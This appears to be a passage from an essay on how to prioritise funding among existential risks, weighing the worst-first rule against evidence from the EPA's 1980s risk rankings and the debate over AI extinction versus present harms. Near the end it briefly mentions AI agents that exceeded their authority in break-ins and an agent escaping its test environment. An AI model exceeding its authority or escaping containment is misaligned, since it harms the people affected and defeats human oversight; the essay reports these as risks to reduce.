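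Fit is a limited guide. Her skill at analysing nanofactories won't prevent any harm if nanofactories are impossible. The good she does also depends on who would have done the work otherwise. In a field with two or three researchers, she might be the only person able to check a key calculation, whereas in AI she might take a job that someone almost as good would otherwise have done.

A shortage of jobs is another constraint. 80,000 Hours warned that APM offers fewer high-impact opportunities, and the programme Snodin proposed would employ only a handful of people. A chemist could learn skills that biosecurity also needs, such as designing better filters or detecting unfamiliar molecules. If the nanotechnology jobs ran out, or a review showed that the machines could not work, she could move to biosecurity without starting again.

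## Should the top-ranked risk be tackled first?

Some people would object to paying a chemist to study nanofactories while nobody knows how to control a superintelligent machine. They are applying the worst-first rule, which is to deal with the largest risk before any smaller one. The rule is appealing because time spent on a smaller risk could have been spent on a larger one.

### The argument premise by premise

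Applied to the three risks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rogue AI is the largest risk, and the ranking is reliable enough to act on.
2. A unit of effort removes more risk where the risk is larger.
3. Returns don't diminish fast enough to change the order.
4. People can handle the risks one after another, so the smaller ones can wait.
5. Effort on nanotechnology is therefore misplaced until people have dealt with AI.

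Ord gives the second premise some support by suggesting that changing the odds of any event by a given factor might take about the same effort. Suppose, similarly, that each unit of effort removes a thousandth of whatever remains of a risk. If the risks are 10% for AI, 3% for biology and 0.5% for nanotechnology (invented figures), the first unit would remove 0.01 percentage points from AI but only 0.0005 from nanotechnology. A funder should then put about 1,200 units into AI before putting any into biology, and nearly 4,800 into AI and biology together before putting any into nanotechnology.

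If effort worked like this, the critics would be right to leave nanotechnology unfunded for a very long time. They would still be wrong to wait until the AI problem was solved, because biology should start to receive money once the risk from AI had fallen to 3%, and nanotechnology once both larger risks had fallen to 0.5%.

### Ranking 31 environmental problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the fullest attempt to apply the rule to public policy. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems by the risk remaining under existing controls. They judged four types of risk separately: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as damaged materials. They used their own judgement where they had no data.

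Their report, *Unfinished Business*, found that the agency's effort was poorly matched to the risks. The agency gave little attention to indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, though it ranked fairly high, and a great deal to abandoned hazardous waste sites, which ranked fairly low. Its priorities followed public opinion more closely than they followed the experts' estimates.

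William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, wanted to use science to separate serious environmental problems from minor ones. He asked the agency's outside scientific advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to review the ranking. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board agreed that the country needed priorities based on risk, and warned that spending on lesser problems at the expense of greater ones would expose society to needlessly high risks.

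But the board was inconsistent about putting the worst risks first. Its first recommendation was to look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, which meant comparing the cost-effectiveness of remedies as well as the size of problems. Its fifth was to focus any money the agency could move on the most serious risks. These recommendations conflict when a serious risk has no good remedy.

Al Alm, who chaired the board's subcommittee on strategy, wrote in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* in 1991 that managers must ultimately rank the potential for reducing risks. A moderately high risk might be cheap to reduce substantially, while a higher one might be expensive and hard to reduce at all.

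### Waste sites and radon

In November 1992, Resources for the Future, a Washington research organisation, held a three-day conference on risk-based priorities in Annapolis, Maryland. *Worst things first?* (1994), edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding, contains the papers. In his opening chapter, reissued in *Worst Things First* (2014), Finkel repeats a comparison from *Fortune* magazine.

The United States was spending at least $6 billion a year to clean up hazardous waste sites, which probably caused fewer than 500 cancer deaths a year. It was spending about $100 million a year on radon, which may have caused as many as 20,000. That is $12 million per potential victim of waste and $5,000 per potential victim of radon.

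The comparison gives a good reason to move some money, even though neither figure is the cost of saving a life, since the programmes didn't save all the potential victims. Suppose another $100 million would have prevented 1% of the radon deaths, or 200 a year. Taking that money from waste sites would have cut their budget by a sixtieth. The cut would have had to cause 200 extra deaths a year to cancel the gain, which is hard to believe when the sites caused fewer than 500 in total.

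Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, warns against inferring priorities from results of this kind. A lawyer may spend longer on an antitrust case than on a simple divorce because the antitrust case is harder, not because she cares more about it. Driesen also points out that if a law makes a company pay for a clean-up, officials can't transfer the company's money to a radon programme. The comparison also counts only cancer deaths, so it leaves out other illnesses and damage to ecosystems.

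Radon was also an easy case for the worst-first rule. It may have caused 40 times as many deaths as waste sites and had a sixtieth of their budget, so its size and its neglect were both reasons to spend more on it. With rogue AI and nanotechnology, the larger risk already receives far more money. Even if the rule worked for radon, that would do little to show that the larger of these two risks should come first.

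### What the critics said at Annapolis

Finkel describes a "hard" and a "soft" version of comparative risk assessment. In the hard version, experts estimate quantities such as deaths, compare them with costs, and recommend whatever reduces risk most for the money. The first President Bush's budget for 1992 had similarly asked agencies to consider the cost per life saved. In the soft version, members of the public work with the experts from an early stage, and the ranking also reflects fairness, dread and mistrust. Some critics objected to both versions because they doubted that ranking problems was the right task.

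**Ranking solutions instead of problems.** Mary O'Brien proposed addressing environmental problems instead of ranking them, and the biologist Barry Commoner argued for preventing pollution. Prevention is attractive partly because a single change can help with several problems. A factory that stops using a toxic solvent protects its workers, the air and the groundwater. A list of separate problems would divide that benefit among three entries, so the change might look unimportant under each.

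John Graham replied that the country needed both pollution prevention and comparative risk assessment. He seems right, because nobody can tell whether halving a problem is worthwhile without some idea of its size. Ranking problems also narrows the search for remedies. The Science Advisory Board's strategy subcommittee looked for remedies for 13 problems, nine of which *Unfinished Business* had ranked high, and produced 60 options. It could hardly have examined every remedy for every problem. But the critics were right that the final step, deciding where to spend money, should depend on comparing remedies.

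Ranking rogue AI highest of the three existential risks can help a funder decide where to look first, but she still has to find a project there worth funding.

**Rankings can hide who bears the harm.** Suppose one pollutant gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and another gives each of 10,000 people in one town a 1% chance. Each would kill 100 people on average, so a ranking by deaths would treat them as equal, even though each person in the town faces 10,000 times the risk. The sociologist Robert Bullard argued at Annapolis for making environmental justice part of such decisions. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who supported ranking, had also told EPA Journal that fairness mattered, pointing out that coal miners in Appalachia would pay much more than the average citizen for reductions in acid rain.

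Vermont's experience suggests that public involvement can help without simply reproducing public fears. In *A focus on risk*, Minard describes a project he directed there, in which a 20-member citizens' committee studied the state's environmental problems for a year. A survey had found that Vermonters worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon. The committee ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the highest risks and put drinking water in the middle. But 20 people who have studied a subject for a year no longer represent the public very well, and the state's budget still reflected the original fears.

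This objection matters less for extinction, which would kill everybody. It still applies to the burdens of prevention and to disasters that some people survive. A ban on a new technology might reduce everyone's risk but put a few thousand engineers out of work, and a ranking of risks would not show their losses.

**Ranking assumes a fixed budget**, so moving money towards the worst problem leaves less for another. Finkel suggests that people might avoid this by agreeing to enlarge the total before dividing it. Minard points out, in reply to those who say government should solve every problem, that decision-makers set priorities every day anyway, often with little information.

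Both have a point. Alm expected the EPA's budget to stay tight, partly because the congressional subcommittee that funded it also had to pay for the space programme and veterans, so officials had to choose. But arguing about how to divide a budget can distract people from its size, which mattered far more in the invented example of the three existential risks.

**Ranking takes time.** Critics at the conference also feared that collecting data would delay work on obvious problems. A rough list can be more useful than a careful one if somebody acts on it sooner. Driesen's history of pollution law gives the critics some support. The EPA regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants in its first two decades under the Clean Air Act. In 1990, Congress listed 189 itself. It also protected some of the agency's scheduling decisions from lawsuits, because arguing about the order of work delayed the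 rules that would help people.

The participants generally agreed that there were several legitimate ways to set priorities, but not on whether they were compatible. They broadly acknowledged that the country wasn't ready to agree on a method, let alone on the priorities. According to Alm, *Unfinished Business* had had little effect on the EPA's priorities. The agency had limited freedom to follow any ranking because Congress wrote its laws and set much of its budget. The episode is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to agree on a ranking and act on it than of how many lives a worst-first policy would save.

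### Whether the premises hold

Rogue AI is probably the largest of the three risks, judging by the estimates of Ord and the superforecasters, although there is no good recent figure for nanotechnology.

Even a correct ranking can be a poor guide to spending, because a funder needs to know how much larger one risk is than another. The Science Advisory Board had trouble even putting risks in order. Its health subcommittee questioned whether any ranking of health risks could be accurate with the data then available, and its ecology subcommittee only sorted problems into high, medium and low.

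The order also depends on how the list is divided. The board complained that the 31 problems followed the EPA's laws and programmes, mixing pollutants such as those in drinking water with sources such as mining waste and groups of people such as workers. If a list of existential risks split a 10% risk from rogue AI into five separate failures of 2% each, engineered biology at 3% would move to the top, although neither risk had changed. Ranking risks by size divided by effort avoids this problem as long as the list splits the effort too. If AI's 500 units of effort were also split into five, each failure would have 2 points of risk and 100 units of effort, the same ratio as before.

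The second premise ignores past effort. If returns are logarithmic, a larger risk loses its advantage once it has attracted proportionately more work.

A risk can also look small because of past efforts to control it. *Unfinished Business* acknowledged that some problems might rank low because the EPA was already controlling them. A city that has few fires because it has a good fire brigade shouldn't close the brigade to pay for something else. A funder should therefore ask what would happen to pandemic risk if biosecurity spending stopped. This is less of a concern for nanotechnology, because no large safety programme is keeping its risk low.

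The third premise may well be true, because nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in any of these fields. On the rough figures for actual risks and spending, nanotechnology scores 40 times as high as AI if returns are logarithmic. If the value of the next unit falls with the square root of spending, nanotechnology scores about 0.40 and AI about 0.32. AI would then come first if nanotechnology were just over 20% less tractable. Anyone who rejects the worst-first argument because returns diminish should say how fast they think this happens.

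The fourth premise is false for biology, because an engineered pandemic could happen before anyone has made AI safe. It is more plausible for nanotechnology, which seems likely to arrive later and to give some warning. But no test could show that people "have dealt with AI", so a funder who waits until then could postpone everything else indefinitely.

Shifrin's *Not by Risk Alone* lists the cost of changing agendas among the things that budgets based on risk alone may overlook. If a laboratory closes its disease-detection programme for ten years and then wants to restart it, it may have lost the staff who knew how to run it.

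Even four true premises about individual risks might not determine which group of projects to choose. In Martin and Pindyck's example with three catastrophes, society would choose a particular one if it could avert only one, but it did best by averting the other two.

### Total spending and the next dollar

"AI should come first" can mean several things. Driesen distinguishes between doing tasks in order, doing some and leaving others undone, and giving some more resources than others. Someone can think AI deserves the most money without thinking that work on nanotechnology should wait or never be done.

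The largest risk may deserve most of the world's total spending even when the next dollar should go elsewhere. In the invented example, AI already had more than its ideal share, so the next unit should have gone to nanotechnology. But if the total doubled from 605 units to 1,210, reaching the ideal shares would mean giving about 396 of the new units to AI, 169 to biology and 40 to nanotechnology. A government planning an increase that large would therefore be right to spend nearly two-thirds of it on AI.

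A donor also needs to know how others will respond to her grant. If another foundation already plans to fund all the useful work on atomically precise manufacturing (APM), her grant for that work might free some of the foundation's money. If the foundation then spent the savings on AI, she would in effect have funded AI.

### When the rule gives the right answer

Tackling the worst risk first works well when the tasks are similar and nobody has started on them. The Clean Air Act gave large sources of hazardous air pollution earlier deadlines than small ones, which makes sense if the same inspectors and equipment can deal with both. A hundred tonnes of a chemical is usually a better target than one tonne. The Superfund law similarly made the EPA list toxic waste sites by relative danger.

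Tackling the top-ranked existential risk first is right when that risk is about as tractable as the others and existing effort isn't already concentrated on it. If returns to funding are logarithmic, a risk 20 times as large as another remains the priority until it has 20 times as much money as the other. If returns diminish more slowly, it remains the priority beyond that point.

By this test, following the rule made much more sense in 2020, when AI safety received far less money. The table uses the low and high ends of Ord's estimate for that year, then the rough figure for today. It keeps the scores of 0.001 for biology and 0.4 for nanotechnology.

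| AI spending ($ million a year) | AI's size ÷ spending | Compared with biology | Compared with nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 times higher | 2.5 times higher |
| 50 | 0.2 | 200 times higher | Half as high |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 times higher | A fortieth as high |

In 2020, AI was both the largest risk and badly neglected, much as radon had been in 1987, so "work on the biggest risk" was close to the right advice. On these figures, the rule still favours AI over biology, but AI spending has grown so much that the rule is now a much less reliable reason to choose AI over nanotechnology.

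A top-ranked risk deserves extra weight if it also comes soonest, as in Cotton-Barratt's timing model. Timing is a better argument for putting AI before nanotechnology than the size of the risk alone.

### Favouring a risk because it is neglected

A funder who learns that neglectedness matters may make the opposite mistake and choose a tiny risk because little is spent on it. Suppose a danger carries a risk of only 0.001 percentage points, and the world spends $10,000 a year on it. On the rough figures, its ratio of risk to spending is ten times AI's. But if the two are equally tractable, that advantage disappears once spending on the small danger reaches $100,000 a year. The funder could easily spend more than the extra $90,000 finding out whether the danger is real.

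Neglect is a reason to fund work on a risk only when there is something useful to do. Thousands of imaginable dangers receive no money, and many deserve none because they are impossible or nobody can affect them. A funder who looks for the least crowded problem will tend to find these. To check her reasoning, she can try to describe what her grant would achieve without mentioning how few others fund the work, and if she can't, she should keep her money. For APM, she might say that the grant would pay for an annual survey of the laboratories and a tested plan for responding to a breakthrough.

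Spreading a little money across every neglected problem can also be a waste. Shifrin argues that a research programme without enough funds to produce significant results might as well receive nothing. Her example is the EPA's 1991 request of $11.3 million for pollution prevention research, which was less than the cost of cleaning up one failed recycling plant. Cutting every programme by the same percentage makes this worse, because the smallest may be left with too little to work at all.

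Critics of nanotechnology funding can fairly cite Elga and colleagues' experiment, in which people spread money too widely. A token grant to each of the three risks would repeat that mistake unless every grant funded a good project.

### Extinction and the harms already here

A related dispute concerns priorities within AI. In 2023, a group of leading AI technologists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that other dangers from AI were as important and much more urgent. They argued that:

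1. A global priority should be urgent as well as important.
2. If the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody, they should shut down their data centres at once. If they didn't, the danger was less urgent.
3. AI was already harming people and would increase inequality and threaten freedom, and work on these problems could start immediately.
4. Whatever a rogue AI might do, people using AI negligently or maliciously would probably be able to do much earlier.
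5. Industry leaders were proposing rules against future rogue systems that would strengthen their own companies' power.

An editorial in *Nature* went further and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price asks why we can't care about both kinds of risk. Governments have to regulate both, and decisions made now may limit what they can do later. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this makes it more important for the two groups to work together.

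The second step in Lazar and colleagues' argument leaves out the case where someone thinks a danger is ten years away and will take ten years to prevent. That person has no reason to shut everything down today, but has good reason to start on prevention now. A city that expects a flood in a decade and needs eight years to build a barrier is in the same position.

Their view of timing also looks less plausible now. They wrote that most signatories probably thought runaway AI would need a significant scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were a present harm caused by systems that exceeded their authority. They weren't cases of rogue AI, but research into why they happened helps with both present harms and the risk of rogue AI.

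The point about industry power has held up better. Suppose a licence to develop advanced AI cost $20 million in tests and legal fees. A company worth $1 trillion could easily afford this, but most new competitors would give up. The rule might reduce the risk of a rogue system while giving a few companies more control over everyone else, and 80,000 Hours also lists extreme concentration of power as a danger. A regulator could lessen the problem by applying the rule only to the most capable models or paying for the tests itself.

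Neither Lazar and colleagues nor Price tries to measure how much one concern displaces the other. A parliament has limited time for legislation, so a long debate about superintelligence could delay a law on automated welfare decisions. But the publicity could persuade the parliament to set up an AI regulator. Researchers could find out which happens more often by comparing budgets, laws and news coverage from before and after extinction became a common topic.

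Some measures reduce both the present harms of AI and the risk of extinction. If companies must report serious incidents, officials can learn about a chatbot that endangers its users and an agent that escapes its test environment. Other measures mainly address one or the other. Auditing hiring software for racial bias may help job applicants a lot but do little to keep a superintelligence under control, and research on shutting down a superintelligence does nothing for someone denied a loan by faulty software. Funders have to weigh these projects separately, and the size of the extinction risk doesn't show that the next dollar would do more good if spent on reducing it.

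Lazar and colleagues also doubt that a society that won't deal with present harms can be trusted to handle worse ones later. This is a good reason to enforce existing rules now, because inspectors who have never made a company fix a dangerous product will struggle to stop a company from releasing a dangerous superintelligence.
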